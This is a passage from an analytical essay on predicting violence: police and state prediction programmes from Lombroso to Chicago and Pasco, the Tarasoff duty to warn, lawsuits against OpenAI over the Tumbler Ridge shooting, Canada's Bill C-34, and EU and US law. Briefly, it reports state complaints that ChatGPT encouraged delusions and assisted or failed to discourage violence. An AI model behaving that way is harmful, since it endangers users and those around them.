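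Publicity about a miss also changes where people set the cut-off next time. Anderson points out that Prevent's failures are well known, but nobody can know how often it succeeds. Police told him that after Southport they received "better safe than sorry" referrals, some below any reasonable threshold. Euronews (2026) reports that referrals reached a record 10,293 in the year to September 2025, up 39%. Of these, 393 involved children aged ten or under, according to STV News' *Nearly 10,000 people referred to UK anti-terror programme in decade high*. The Home Office cautions that it can't attribute the trend directly to the Southport attack, according to Counter Terror Business' *Prevent referrals at record levels*.

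More referrals will help only if somebody has the time and skill to deal with them. Lucas (2026) reports in *'Expanded' prevent system needed, says DfE boss* that Kate Dixon of the Department for Education told the inquiry the existing system is "not working" for schools. The Government Office for Science's *Current evidence around the cause of violence-fixated individuals* (2026) records experts' view that risk factors differ from case to case, which makes such people hard to identify, and that there is little evidence about which interventions work.

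The Home Office has also made a narrower change that requires police to get a senior officer's approval before closing the case of anyone referred to Prevent for a second time. This directs extra attention to people about whom evidence is building up, as it was with Rudakubana, without requiring teachers to report more children.

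## Police and state programmes that acted on predictions about individuals

People whom the police refer to Prevent can turn down its support, but the people whom other programmes singled out had no such choice. Some of the ideas behind those programmes are much older than computers.

### Born criminals and "asocial" people

In *L'uomo delinquente* (1876), the Italian doctor Cesare Lombroso argued that many criminals are throwbacks to an earlier stage of human evolution, and that a doctor can recognise them by their bodies. His signs included heavy jaws, protruding ears, long arms and a high tolerance of pain. He thought a born criminal could hardly help offending, so his followers wanted judges to base sentences on how dangerous a person was, not only on what he had done. They considered this safer, and also more humane because a man who had stolen once out of need could be released sooner.

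The English prison doctor Charles Goring tested the theory by measuring about 3,000 convicts and comparing them with groups such as students and soldiers. He reported in *The English Convict* (1913) that the convicts were smaller on average, but that there was no criminal physical type. By then, though, many lawyers and police officers had accepted that the state should lock people up for what they were likely to do.

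German detectives argued in the 1920s that a small group of career criminals committed most thefts. In November 1933 the Nazi government let courts detain "dangerous habitual criminals" indefinitely after their sentences. That month Prussia's police gained a similar power, which they could use without a court's approval. They used criminal records to pick out "professional criminals", mostly people with at least three convictions, and sent a few hundred of them to concentration camps.

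A decree of December 1937 extended this police detention to the whole country and to people who had committed no crime but whom officers considered "asocial", such as beggars, prostitutes, Roma and men who had turned down work. In June 1938 the police leadership ordered each regional criminal police headquarters to arrest at least 200 men, a minimum that did not depend on how many dangerous people lived in the region. The raids that spring and summer put about 10,000 people in the camps, where many died.

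Crime fell in Germany in the 1930s and the police claimed credit, but unemployment was falling too. The detentions ended only with Germany's defeat in 1945. The German parliament did not formally recognise these prisoners as victims of Nazism until 2020.

### Tests for young children

Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck, a married couple who studied crime at Harvard Law School, wanted to identify boys at risk of delinquency early enough to help them. For *Unraveling Juvenile Delinquency* (1950), they compared 500 delinquent boys from Boston with 500 non-delinquent boys of similar age, intelligence, ethnic background and neighbourhood. They then made a scoring table from five facts about a boy's family: how his father disciplined him, how closely his mother supervised him, how much affection each parent showed him and how close the family was.

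Half of the boys in the sample were delinquent, a far larger share than in any ordinary school. The sociologist Albert Reiss pointed out in 1951 that the table would therefore exaggerate the risk for most children. Edgcomb's study of self-harm had the same flaw seventy years later.

From 1952, New York City's Youth Board tried the table on boys starting school in high-delinquency neighbourhoods. Social workers visited their homes and rated the families. After ten years the board reported that 28 of the 33 boys rated as probable delinquents had got into serious trouble, compared with seven of the 243 rated as safe. But the board had changed the table during the trial, partly because so many families had no father at home to rate, and critics thought it had claimed success too soon. Some of the boys rated as at risk got therapy at a child guidance clinic, but they did no better than similar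 boys who got none.

Arnold Hutschnecker, a New York doctor who had once treated Richard Nixon, suggested in a memorandum to the president that the government give psychological tests to every American child aged six to eight to find those with violent or homicidal tendencies. Those children would get treatment, and older children who did not respond might go to special camps. Hutschnecker argued that treating disturbed children early would reduce crime more than rebuilding slums would. John Ehrlichman, one of Nixon's senior aides, sent the idea to the Department of Health, Education and Welfare at the end of 1969 and asked about pilot projects.

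The plan became public in April 1970, and the department rejected it. Its mental health officials objected that no test could reliably predict which children would become violent, and that a wrong label could harm a child. The country had about 12 million children of that age, so a test that wrongly labelled one in a hundred harmless children as potentially violent would have mislabelled about 120,000.

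### Watching passengers for signs of fear

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at American airports, tried to recognise terrorists by their behaviour. In its SPOT programme (Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques), officers gave passengers points for signs of stress, fear and deception. Passengers with enough points had to answer questions and let officers search them and their bags. Those with even more points had to talk to the police.

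The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2010 that about 2 billion passengers had used airports with SPOT between 2004 and 2008. Officers sent 152,000 of them for extra screening, and police arrested about 1,100, mostly for immigration offences, outstanding warrants and forged documents. The TSA could not show that any of them was a terrorist. At least 16 people later linked to terrorist plots had passed through airports that used SPOT, though nobody knows whether they behaved suspiciously there.

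The TSA argued that a trained observer might notice an attacker whose weapon a scanner would miss. An extra search is a mild action, so it could be worth doing even if nearly everyone searched is harmless. But choosing passengers by behavioural signs still has to work better than choosing them at random. A 2011 study for the Department of Homeland Security found that it did, but the GAO found serious flaws in the study. In 2013 the GAO drew on reviews covering more than 400 studies of lie detection and concluded that people who judge by behaviour do about as well as chance, or slightly better. It advised Congress to limit funding for the programme, which had already cost about $900 million.

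Managers could also count arrests for forged papers as results. In 2012 more than 30 officers at Boston's airport complained that colleagues were singling out Black, Hispanic and Middle Eastern passengers, partly because managers wanted more referrals to the police. The TSA later cut its list of behavioural signs to 36 and moved its specialist officers back into ordinary screening. In 2017 the GAO found no valid evidence for 28 of the 36 signs.

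### Chicago's list of people likely to be shot

In 2012, the Chicago police began scoring people on their risk of being involved in a shooting. The first version of the Strategic Subject List predicted who would be murdered. It counted how often a person had been arrested with someone who later became a homicide victim, or with an associate of that victim. Police staff reviewed the results, and district commanders received 426 names in March 2013.

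Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, evaluated this pilot for the research institute RAND. Over the next year, 405 people were victims of homicide in Chicago:

| Group | People | Killed within a year | Share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 426 | 3 | 0.7% |
| Not on the list, but linked to a homicide victim through arrests | 17,754 | 64 | 0.4% |
| Other people with an arrest record | 855,527 | 253 | 0.03% |
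| No criminal record | about 2 million | 85 | 0.004% |

The software did identify people in unusual danger, as those on the list were more than 150 times as likely to be killed as people without a record. Yet 423 of the 426 people listed survived the year, and 402 of the 405 people who were killed were not on the list. Offering protection to everyone with such a link would have reached 67 of the victims, but officers would have had to contact more than 18,000 people.

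To measure how being on the list affected people, the researchers compared them with people who had similar scores but weren't on it. Such people existed because each district was supposed to get its own 20 highest scorers and police staff had some choice over the names. The researchers weighted the comparison group to match the listed people on age, criminal record and links to victims. The listed people were no less likely to be shot or killed than the comparison group. Homicides in the city fell by about four a month when the list was introduced, but the researchers found similar drops when they ran the same test with invented starting dates several months earlier.

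Listed people were, however, 2.9 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, though the numbers were tiny (nine people, against five in the matched group). Police told the researchers that when there was a shooting, officers looked for possible suspects on the list, even though it was a list of likely victims. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that this may have solved some shootings, but warn that it raises questions about privacy and civil rights.

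Commanders received almost no guidance. Most told their officers to make contact with the people on the list, at home or whenever they noticed them. At more than two-thirds of the district presentations the researchers watched, nobody mentioned the list.

According to Fortune (2016), the police replied that RAND had tested an early version that had since "evolved greatly", and that the programme did not use race. The developers said that 29% of the 400 people ranked highest by a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. The comparable figure for the first list was 6.8% over 12 months, counting people who were shot and people arrested for a shooting. The model had probably improved, but the 29% figure doesn't show how many of those people fired a gun.

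### How 426 names became 399,412 scores

By July 2018 the Chicago police held scores for 399,412 people, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020). That figure is not directly comparable with the pilot's shortlist, because the pilot also scored many people who never made the list. Later, any officer could look up a score. The police scored everyone arrested in the previous four years, including people arrested for a non-violent misdemeanour. Someone who had been shot but never arrested got no score, because the police had no identification number for victims.

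Police could also put the scores to new uses, such as choosing people for visits offering help, for tougher prosecution and for operations against gangs. From 2015 officers wrote scores into arrest reports, which other agencies could read. The county sheriff had direct access, and the mayor's office sometimes learned whether a person involved in a shooting had a score. Senior technical staff incorrectly told the inspectors that no outside agency had access.

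Some commanders also misunderstood what a score meant. One estimated that 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but 16% were confirmed members according to police data. The scores were often out of date because nobody updated them between August 2016 and January 2019.

The Chicago Police Department described the visits as a way to warn people at risk and put them in touch with social services. But under the department's own orders, someone who had received a visit could face harsher charges the next time he was arrested. The scores also included arrests that never led to a conviction, so an arrest could count against a man even after a court had acquitted him.

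The police could also raise a person's score by acting on it. Listed people were about 50% more likely than the matched group to have at least one street contact on record, and more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Later versions of the model used arrests to calculate risk, so an arrest prompted by the list could move the same person higher on it. The RAND study doesn't prove that this happened often, because the increase in arrests of all kinds was small enough to be due to chance. But it could still happen, and Pollanen's proof shows that heavier policing of harmless people lowers the share of flags that are correct.

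Chicago ended the programme in November 2019, after receiving $3.8 million in federal grants to develop the models. Neither RAND nor the police had evaluated versions two to five. There is better support for the idea of concentrating on a few people at high risk. According to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, most of two dozen evaluated programmes that gave such people a direct warning and an offer of help reduced violence. These programmes differ greatly from secret scoring because police officers and community workers tell people openly why they have come.

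### Pasco County's visits to families

Chris Nocco became sheriff of Pasco County, Florida, in 2011 and promised to stop crimes before they happened. He was mainly concerned with burglary and theft. *Targeted*, a Tampa Bay Times investigation published in September 2020, describes how his office chose its targets. A computer gave people points each time police arrested or suspected them, even if prosecutors later dropped the charges. Every three months, analysts went through the highest scorers and picked about 100 "prolific offenders" by hand.

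Deputies then visited these people at home repeatedly. They made more than 12,500 such checks between September 2015 and the investigation, and almost 1,000 people had been targets. At least one in ten was under 18. Deputies went to the home of a 15-year-old, Rio Wojtecki, at least 21 times in about five months. His only charges at the time came from stealing motorised bicycles with a friend, and a probation officer was already checking on him.

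Royce Rodgers, a former corporal who later joined a lawsuit against the sheriff, called the job "directed harassment". If a family wouldn't talk, his team looked for an offence, even using a tape measure on the grass. One evening they saw a teenage target through a window with another boy, who was smoking. Neither would come out. "We couldn't get the kids," Rodgers recalled. "So we arrested the dad." Prosecutors dropped those charges, but deputies arrested the father twice more within about three months.

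Darlene Deegan, whose son was addicted to opioids, was fined $3,000 for minor housing code violations, according to Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program to Settle Lawsuit* (2024). The sheriff's programme punished her for what software and analysts thought her son might do.

During the visits, deputies also recorded whom a target was seeing, what he said and which school he would attend, and they added his relatives and friends to the system. Under the sheriff's manual, a person's score rose if they missed a court date or appeared in five or more police reports, even as a witness or a victim. If only a quarter of the visits to Rio's house had produced a report naming him, he would have reached that threshold without doing anything. A fine for long grass could also lead to a higher score if the person fined missed the resulting court date.

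Nocco's office defended all of this in more than 30 pages of replies, which the Tampa Bay Times excerpted in *Read the Pasco Sheriff’s Office response to our investigation*. The office said the list was based on criminal history and blind to race. The reporters found no sign that the programme singled out people by race. The office also gave the records of the people interviewed, some of them long, and pointed out that residential burglaries had fallen by 74% since 2011. Two parents told the newspaper they were glad of the deputies' help with their children.

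However, property crime had fallen at similar rates in the seven largest neighbouring jurisdictions. The sheriff's office replied that many of those agencies used the same approach, but most of the agencies the newspaper asked said they did not use algorithms to choose people. Violent crime per head rose by 4% to 8% in Pasco, depending on whose figures one uses, while it fell in all seven other jurisdictions. A comparison of eight places can't show that the visits caused the rise, but it doesn't support the claim that they made the county safer.

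The programme still expanded. In 2019 the sheriff's office announced plans to keep track of people whom doctors had repeatedly committed to psychiatric hospitals. It also had a separate list of schoolchildren, based on facts a teacher might use to decide who needs a counsellor. A single D grade in a semester, three or four absences in a quarter or being the victim of a crime counted as a sign of risk, according to Techdirt's *Florida Sheriff’s Office Agrees To End ‘Predictive Policing’ Program That Targeted Students*.

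Four residents sued in 2021. Three were not on the list themselves but had children who were, according to the Institute for Justice (2025), the law firm representing them. In December 2024, on the eve of the trial, the sheriff's office settled for $105,000 and promised never to restart the programme. According to the firm's announcement, *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), the sheriff admitted violating the plaintiffs' rights: deputies had gone beyond what a visitor may do at someone's door, interfered with family relationships and infringed the plaintiffs' liberty without due process. The firm had also found an email in which a deputy wrote that the goal was to get targets "to move away or go to prison".

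### A database to protect children

Bristol's programme began with social workers in 2015, when a team from the city council and Avon and Somerset Police started to combine their records so that staff could see when a child was in trouble. A school might know about a pupil's absences while the police knew about violence at home. Gary Davies, who led the team, believes the database helped protect children, and outside reviewers found that child protection staff considered it useful.

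The same data then went into models that scored children for their risk of sexual or criminal exploitation. Wilding and Burgess report in *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted* that the police wanted to extend the scores from Bristol to the whole force area, which covers five councils. They could not get the other councils' data, so the force rebuilt the models from police records alone. Staff soon noticed that children they knew to be vulnerable were missing from the results, and that some recent victims of sexual offences scored lower than burglars. The council had stopped using both models by June 2023. Reviewers couldn't test them properly because nobody could find the source code.

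The police built at least 23 models and released data for 13 of them. An outside analyst found that most of the 13 were often wrong about the people they flagged. One model for predicting burglars was right less than 10% of the time, though the force says it never used it. By contrast, about three in four of the people flagged by the model behind the force's Offender Management App go on to offend, but the model flags only a third of those who will. The three-in-four share is higher than for any murder predictor because the app predicts offending in general, which is common among people the police already know.

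John Pegram, who leads a local group that monitors the police, had to hire solicitors before the force would confirm that he was on the app. The force later told him he had no score, because nothing had linked him to an offence for two years. It still holds a profile of him, and he is preparing to challenge it in court. Gary Davies remembers residents telling his team that they didn't mind the council using their data to support them, as long as nobody used it against them.

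### Britain's murder prediction project

The Homicide Prediction Project, which the Ministry of Justice began in January 2023, is not publicly known to have led to any visits or arrests. The Ministry of Justice (2023) described it as research that would not affect anyone's treatment in the justice system, and said it had no plans to give predictions to the police. The ministry wanted to know whether newer methods would improve on the formula it already uses to estimate the risk of serious reoffending, and whether adding local police records would help. This is a reasonable question, because probation officers already rely on such scores and a better formula could mean that fewer people are wrongly rated as high or low risk.

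The main dispute is over whose data the ministry used. The ministry told the public that it had studied only people convicted before 2015 who had also been through a full risk assessment. Statewatch argues that the data from Greater Manchester Police covered many others, including victims and people with safeguarding concerns. Computing's *Government’s 'murder prediction' tool is based on ‘racist’ data* reports that the agreement mentions the age at which a person first appeared as a victim, including of domestic abuse. Both accounts could be partly right, since many convicted people have also been victims. Even then, a woman whose partner beat her before her own conviction might get a higher risk score because of the abuse.

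Statewatch also fears that the model will repeat the biases of police records. It cites the ministry's own research, which found that the existing OASys scores predicted reoffending less accurately for Black, Asian and mixed-race offenders than for white offenders. It considers the project's health data far too sensitive for this purpose and wants the ministry to stop the project.

The promise that this is only research deserves some caution. Desmarais notes in *Can governments stop killings before they happen?* that the ministry's data protection assessment planned a final report that would consider "future operationalisation", meaning use in practice. This doesn't contradict the promise, because researchers often consider how others might use their results, but it does mean that officials had a later use in mind. Bristol shows how quickly data gathered for one purpose can be used for another.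 According to eucrim, the ministry is also due to replace OASys in 2026 with new digital tools, which would be an obvious place to use a successful model.

The project was supposed to end in December 2024. Two months earlier, the Ministry of Justice (2024) wrote that the project's status had changed too little to justify a new answer and that nobody had carried out an internal review. Officials have since renamed the project "Sharing Data to Improve Risk Assessment", and in April 2025 they promised a report "in due course". The ministry does not appear to have published one. *Police.AI*, a 2026 commentary from the defence and security institute RUSI, mentions the project and its new name but no results.

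Without results, nobody can work out how many harmless people the model would flag. Suppose it scored 300,000 people, 150 of whom would kill someone in the next few years, and it flagged half of those 150 and 5% of everyone else. It would flag 75 future killers and about 15,000 people who would not kill anyone in that time. Probation officers could perhaps use that list to decide who gets an extra appointment, but it would be a terrible reason to keep anyone in prison.

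### If every prediction had been right

Even if every teenager on Pasco's list had been about to break into a house, deputies would have been wrong to arrest a father because they couldn't get at his son, or to fine a mother until she cooperated. The sheriff's admissions in the settlement were about how deputies treated people and did not depend on the list's accuracy. The German camps are the extreme case. Many of the burglars held there would probably have burgled again, but that could never justify holding them without trial, let alone killing them.

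Other harms came from mistakes, and better predictions would have prevented most of them. An acquitted man in Chicago had a higher score because police had wrongly arrested him, and a nervous flyer had to let strangers search her because she looked frightened. Hutschnecker's tests would have sent harmless children for treatment.

The people on Chicago's first list were in danger, as it had predicted, but officers treated them as if it had predicted that they were dangerous. A more accurate list would not have corrected this mistake, and might have made officers more confident in their misreading.

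Better predictions wouldn't have helped people get off a list, either. Dalanea Taylor had been arrested 14 times before she turned 17, and the points she got as a child may well have fairly measured her risk at the time. She went to prison and says she then stopped breaking the law. Nine months after her release, with no new arrest, deputies knocked on her door at 7.32 on New Year's morning. They noted that she was pregnant and staying out of trouble, and that they would go on monitoring her for a "couple of years".

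## What the law requires and forbids on the strength of a prediction

Residents sued the Pasco sheriff because his deputies acted on predictions, while families have sued therapists, and now an AI company, for failing to act on a prediction.

### The duty to protect an identifiable victim

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a woman. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff, who had rejected him. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. Officers thought he seemed rational and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. The psychologist's superior then ordered staff to take no further action. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her that October.

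Her parents sued. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that if therapists determine that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, or should have determined it by the standards of their profession, they must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That might mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking some other step.

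Psychiatrists objected that they couldn't predict violence reliably. The majority called the risk of unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives that might be saved, and pointed out that the psychologist in this case had predicted correctly. Justice Stanley Mosk agreed about the psychologist but would not have extended the duty to therapists who merely *should* have foreseen violence, because he doubted that the profession had reliable standards for predicting it, a doubt that research over the following decade supported.

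The same court limited the duty in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980). The county had released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in the neighbourhood but not which one, and within a day he killed a child there. The court found no duty to warn because he had threatened no identifiable victim. California's legislature later narrowed therapists' liability to cases where the patient has told them of a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable person. Many other states impose similar duties, while some permit therapists to break confidentiality but don't require it.

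### Whether the duty saved lives

The economist Griffin Edwards estimated in *Doing Their Duty* (2014) that mandatory duties to warn raised homicides by 5%. States adopted these laws at different times and in different forms, so he could compare changes in homicide rates in states that imposed a duty with changes over the same years in states that didn't. His model also allowed for lasting differences between states and for national trends.

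His explanation is that patients hide their violent thoughts or stay away when they know a therapist may report them, and that therapists avoid patients who seem dangerous, so people who need treatment don't get it.

That could well happen, but the estimate of 5% seems too large. It covers all homicides, and people who are in treatment, or would be without these laws, probably commit only a small share of them. If they committed one in ten, the laws would have to increase their killings by half to raise the total by 5%. Many patients have never heard of the rule. Homicide also rose and fell sharply in those decades for other reasons, such as the crack trade, which didn't reach every state at the same time. Edwards had figures for states, not patients, so he couldn't check whether anyone had avoided treatment. Econometricians have since shown that such comparisons can give wrong estimates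 when states change their laws in different years and the effects grow over time.

His study is still a useful warning for anyone who wants to extend the duty to chatbots. A man who might have told ChatGPT about his rage and followed its advice to call a crisis line may tell nobody if he expects the police to visit him.

### Why fear of lawsuits leads to over-reporting

If a company can be sued for missing an attacker but not for reporting a harmless person, it will save money by reporting on very weak evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that each missed attacker costs the company $10 million in damages, a report costs $500 to prepare and protects the company from being sued, and a mistaken police visit does $20,000 of harm to the person visited.

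| What the company pays for | Chance of an attack above which reporting saves it money |
|---|---|
| Missed attackers and the cost of reports | 1 in 20,000 |
| The same, plus the harm of mistaken visits | about 1 in 490 |

In the example of a chatbot with 1.2 billion users, one flagged user in 1,334 was dangerous. A company that paid nothing for mistaken police visits would save money by sending all 1.2 million flagged names to the police without reading any chats. It would need better evidence before reporting anyone if it had to compensate the people visited by mistake.

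A user whom a company wrongly reports has few legal grounds to sue in the United States. The Stored Communications Act lets online services hand over messages when they believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury, though it is unclear how far the act covers chatbots.

American law on images of child sexual abuse already has this imbalance. It fines companies that knowingly fail to report such images and protects most companies that report them. In 2021 Google reported a San Francisco father who had photographed his toddler's infection for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account, as Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times in 2022.

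Liability can also discourage a company from looking for threats. It is hard to blame a company for ignoring a threat that its staff never saw, so a lawyer might advise it to stop reading chats altogether. To prevent that, a court or legislature would have to make companies liable for threats they *should* have known about, and Mosk rejected that part of the Tarasoff rule.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

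Families of the Tumbler Ridge victims already had seven lawsuits before the federal court in northern California when 30 more people, including school staff and pupils, announced suits against OpenAI in September (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*).

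The province filed its own suit on 21 September, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, also said that OpenAI had refused to share the attacker's chat history with the government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

To win on negligence, the plaintiffs must show that OpenAI owed the victims a duty. American courts don't usually hold people responsible for failing to stop someone else's crime. *Tarasoff* made an exception because of the special relationship between therapist and patient, and the plaintiffs need to show a comparable relationship. Their strongest fact is that OpenAI's staff read the chats and took them seriously enough to ban the user. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports the province's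 allegation that company leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, though OpenAI has denied that its public relations department overruled investigators. But OpenAI never undertook to treat the user, and a California court could ask whether she had identified any victim.

British Columbia also accuses OpenAI of designing an unsafe product, according to TechSpot's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). That claim could succeed even if the company had no duty to call the police, because it concerns how ChatGPT behaved.

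In September OpenAI filed dozens of motions asking the California court to dismiss the victims' suits. It argued that they belong in British Columbia because they involve the province's police, schools, mental health care and gun laws (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The location matters because *Tarasoff* doesn't bind Canadian judges and Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering. The California court does not appear to have ruled on the motions yet.

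Eight American state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, after Florida sued in June. They accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and their complaints describe it encouraging delusions and assisting or failing to discourage violence, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026). The suits mainly concern what the chatbot told people and how OpenAI advertised it, so the states could win without establishing a duty to report anybody.

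### What Canada's Bill C-34 requires

As introduced on 10 June 2026, *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), the Safe Social Media Act, does not require a chatbot company to tell the police about a dangerous user. Marc Miller, the Canadian minister behind the bill, nevertheless mentioned Tumbler Ridge when he defended it before a parliamentary committee.

| Situation | What the bill provides |
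|---|---|
| A company could search chats for harmful content | It doesn't have to |
| A user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone | The chatbot must break off and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people |
| Content gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person | A new Digital Safety Commission must issue guidelines on when the company "should" notify the RCMP |
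| The company has notified the police | It must tell the Commission how often, which forces and in what circumstances |

The threshold in the guidelines is low. In Canadian law, reasonable grounds to *suspect* require only a reasonable possibility, a lower standard than reasonable grounds to believe, and the guidelines require suspicion only of a *risk*. They don't require the danger to be imminent, whereas OpenAI's own policy still does. If companies followed these guidelines, they would probably refer many more people.

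The guidelines would be advisory, but companies might not be free to ignore them in practice, because a future victim's lawyer would surely cite them as evidence of what a careful company does. The Commission could also issue binding regulations on how companies must respond when users express violent intentions, and the wording looks broad enough to include mandatory reporting. Before issuing the guidelines, the Commission would have to consult the Privacy Commissioner and explain why it rejected any of the advice. The bill doesn't require this for regulations about violent intentions, even though the stakes for users would be higher.

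In an opinion piece for the Epoch Times, a Canadian civil liberties group argues that unclear duties and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue will push companies to monitor more. The group overlooks that the bill doesn't require searching and sets no penalty for ignoring the guidelines. But a company can't interrupt a user who expresses violent intent unless its software recognises that intent, so it will have to analyse chats automatically anyway.

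The bill would improve on what OpenAI publishes now. Companies would have to describe their criteria for notifying the police, "if any", and normally publish the number of notifications and the forces they contacted. They would not have to find out how many of the people they reported were harmless. The chatbot provisions also give users no right to be told about a report or to appeal against it.

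Even if this law had been in force in June 2025, OpenAI would not have had to call the police about Van Rootselaar. ChatGPT would have had to direct her to a crisis service if she expressed an intention to kill, but it's less clear that role-play would have counted as expressing one.

The bill is not yet law. MPs debated it in October and sent it to the heritage committee. *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026) reports that by 5 December the committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year. The bill then needs another vote in the House of Commons, where the government has a majority, and the approval of the Senate. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) reports that an opposition MP told the House that, by the government's own estimate, setting up the regulator and issuing its rules would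 take 12 to 18 months or more.

Much of the bill's substance would come later still. In testimony to the committee on 1 December, published as *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, Geist (2026) counted 50 key decisions that the bill leaves to the cabinet or the future Commission. Department of Justice Canada's Charter Statement, *Bill C-34* (2026), lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable search among the rights that the bill may affect. A duty to report private chats would put both at greater risk.

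California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, is closer to the Canadian crisis rule than to a reporting duty. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, but the law doesn't require them to report threats against others.

### Europe's reporting duty and its ban on profiling

The European Union already has a stricter reporting rule than the one Canada is considering. Under Article 18 of its Digital Services Act, a hosting service must promptly inform the authorities if it becomes aware of information suggesting that a crime threatening someone's life or safety is likely. A hosting service is one that stores information at a user's request, and it is unsettled whether that includes a chatbot that saves conversations. The act does not let governments impose a general duty to monitor users.

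Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act has forbidden anyone to market, put into service or use an AI system that predicts the risk of a person committing an offence "based solely on" profiling or an assessment of their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone. Examples of characteristics in the act's preamble include nationality, number of children, level of debt and type of car. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

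The ban exempts AI that supports a human assessment of whether someone is involved in criminal activity, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. For example, an investigator with evidence that a man has bought explosives may use AI to help assess it, but she may not use AI to derive a suspicion from his personality.

The word "solely" leaves a large gap. Chicago's scores used arrests and Pasco's used police reports, so a European police force with a similar system could argue that it relied on more than profiling. The act treats many such systems as "high-risk", so they are legal but must meet requirements on testing, records and human oversight.

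The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which don't bind courts, explain when the ban covers private companies. It can apply if they predict crime on behalf of the police or because a law requires them to assess the risk of crime, as banks must when they screen customers for money laundering. It doesn't apply to a company that profiles customers in its ordinary business to protect its own interests, if it assesses the risk of crime only incidentally.

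Software that flags a written threat is therefore probably legal, because what the user typed is a verifiable fact and the threat may itself be a crime. Software that flagged someone as a future attacker only because it inferred from his chats that he was callous and resentful would be making the kind of prediction the ban describes. Adding a human reviewer who looked only at the same personality profile wouldn't bring it within the exception. Flagging users for OpenAI's "subtle warning signs" could be legal or banned, depending on whether the signs are things a user says about violence or guesses about his character.

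If a company's staff were assessing whether a user would commit violence in order to decide whether to call the police, the company would find it hard to argue that it scans chats to enforce its own rules and that any prediction of crime is incidental. If Article 18 covers chatbots, the company would also be acting partly under a legal obligation, which makes the ban more likely to apply. No court appears to have decided the question.

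### When words are a crime

Police don't need evidence of a crime to knock on someone's door and ask questions, so a referral can lead to a visit even if the user's words were legal. In the United States, punishing the user for those words is much harder because the Constitution protects most violent talk, including jokes and political exaggeration. It doesn't protect "true threats", which are statements that seriously express an intent to commit unlawful violence.

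In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a man had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, including "Die. Don't need you." She blocked him repeatedly, but he kept opening new accounts. Colorado's courts had convicted him on the basis that a reasonable person would find the messages threatening. The US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must also show that the speaker was at least reckless, meaning that he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would view his words as threatening violence. They don't have to show that he planned to carry out the threat.

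The Court also wrote that whether a statement is a threat depends on what it conveys to "the person on the other end", and there may be no such person when someone types to Claude.

Older cases about private writing offer some guidance:

- In *Porter v. Ascension Parish School Board* (2004), a boy had drawn his school under attack and left the drawing at home for two years, until his brother accidentally took it to school. A federal appeals court held that it wasn't a true threat because he had never knowingly communicated it to anyone.
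- In *Doe v. Pulaski County Special School District* (2002), another appeals court ruled against a boy who had written at home about killing his former girlfriend. He had let a friend read the letter, and the friend gave it to her.
- In *United States v. Alkhabaz* (1997), a Michigan student had exchanged emails with another man about abducting and hurting girls. A third appeals court found no threat, because neither man had written the emails to intimidate anyone. This is the closest of the three to violent role-play with a chatbot, though other courts have not all adopted its test.

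The Florida woman's case may force a court to apply such reasoning to AI. The state's law covers a threat sent "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person". According to the arrest report, Anthropic's reviewers viewed her messages, so prosecutors can argue that the messages meet that condition. They must still prove recklessness. If she thought of Claude as a diary and believed that only software would read it, she can hardly have ignored a risk of alarming someone. The case against her is stronger if she knew that staff read flagged chats. Publicity about police referrals will make it harder for later users to say they didn't know this.

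No American court appears to have ruled yet on whether words typed only to a chatbot can be a true threat. They probably can, but only if the user expects a person to read them. Words that are not a true threat may still be good evidence of a different crime, such as an attempt, if the user has also begun to carry out a plan.

### When the state may lock someone up

A threat conviction punishes something a person has already done. American law also lets the state detain people for what they may do, but it almost always requires something besides a prediction.

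| Type of detention | What the state must show besides danger | Standard of proof of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Federal detention before trial | An arrest and a qualifying serious charge | Clear and convincing evidence |
| Commitment to a psychiatric hospital | Mental illness | At least clear and convincing evidence |
| Kansas's commitment of sexual offenders | A past charge or conviction, and a mental abnormality or personality disorder | Beyond reasonable doubt |

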